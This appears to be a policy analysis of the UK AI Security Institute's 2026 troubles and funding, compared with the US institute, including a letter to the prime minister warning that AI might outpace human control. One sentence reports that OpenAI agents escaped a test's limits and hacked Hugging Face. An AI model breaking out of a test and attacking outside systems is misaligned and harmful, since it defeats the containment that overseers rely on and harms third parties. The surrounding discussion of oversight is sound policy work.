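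Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted.

The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The institute also couldn't make up any pre-release test it had missed once the model was on sale.

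Nobody in the British government chose this interruption. De Zoete and the testers were in their posts, and the prime minister wanted them to carry on. A fixed term or a more permanent staff would have made no difference.

Critics had worried about this weakness for some time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, consider the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But they point out that it relies on goodwill because it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

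A British law requiring access would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but it would help less if the US government stopped the company from sharing its models. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If Britain demanded early access to a model that American law prevented the company from sharing, the company's easiest option would be to delay the model's release in Britain.

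Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms meet a high standard and study ways to verify what AI agents have done and who controls them. This would make the institute harder to cripple from abroad. It could also weaken the commitment to testing before release, because the same technical staff would have to do the new work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them.

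### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders sent Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne, who had asked the question, published the transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

In the letter, De Zoete and Burnikell reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate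 for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

There is good evidence that the institute's original concern outlasted its change of name. Hersey had interpreted the appointment of Beaumont, a director from an intelligence agency, as a step away from safety and towards security and defence. But a year later, the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister to warn him about losing control of AI, one of the fears behind the Bletchley summit.

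The letter is weaker evidence that the institute can publish what it likes, because Burnham asked for it to be published (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and an alarming letter helped him make the case for doing so. It would be a harder test if the institute found that a model Ilott's taskforce wanted to put into hospitals was easy to hijack. Ministers would then have a reason to ask for a delay, and no law would oblige the institute to publish.

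The AI Security Institute has also kept publishing. Its work includes a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and a comparison of hacking ability in leading models. The comparison found that recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Unlike CAISI, the institute has not had a public order to stop.

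### Research and money

In June 2026 the institute's research agenda covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological dangers, alignment, control and societal resilience. Its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 each. A future minister could refuse to fund another round, but the funded teams would have their own reasons to complain and be harder to silence than officials.

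The clearest loss was the work on bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle excluded in 2025. He announced the decision publicly and explained it to a parliamentary committee, so critics could object. A fixed term for the director should not have prevented it, unless one thinks that officials rather than ministers should choose which risks a government studies.

The institute's future funding is unclear. The government's November announcement mentioned another £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £500 million covers testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The institute will get only part of it, and the announcement doesn't specify how much.

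### What the two institutes can and cannot show

| | British institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Director's legal protection | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| Changes of head per year | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Longest period without a named director | A few weeks at most | About 14 months |
| Staff in mid-2026 | 200 to 250 | About 80 at most |
| Annual budget | $80 million to $90 million | $10 million |
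| Testing before release | Interrupted in September 2026, then allowed again | Continued |
| Published evaluations | Continued | Almost stopped from June 2026 |
| Research | Dropped bias and free speech, kept alignment and control | Similar methods, different aims |

The two institutes had almost the same tenure rules, so those rules can't explain why one kept publishing and the other nearly stopped. Neither institute has tried a fixed term, so it might still help.

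The British institute had more money, staff and political support, and each could explain the difference. Their effects are hard to separate, because a government that wants an institute will usually fund it, and the funding pays for staff. Sunak founded the institute, Starmer's government kept it and Burnham moved it closer to himself. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that Sunak deserved credit for establishing it, whereas Lutnick did not speak about his predecessors' work in that way.

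Two other differences complicate the comparison. British directors came from a civil service that could give them another job nearby, as it did for Ilott and Beaumont, whereas Kelly and Fall left the US institute altogether. The British government also has less to lose from an unfavourable report on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither is British, while American officials have to consider how it would affect two of their country's most important companies.

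The British institute has never worked under a prime minister who wanted it to stop testing and publishing, but the next election could produce one. If the institute then continued this work under its present rules, the case for fixed terms would look weaker. If it stopped despite keeping the same budget and staff, that would be evidence against the claim that money is enough.
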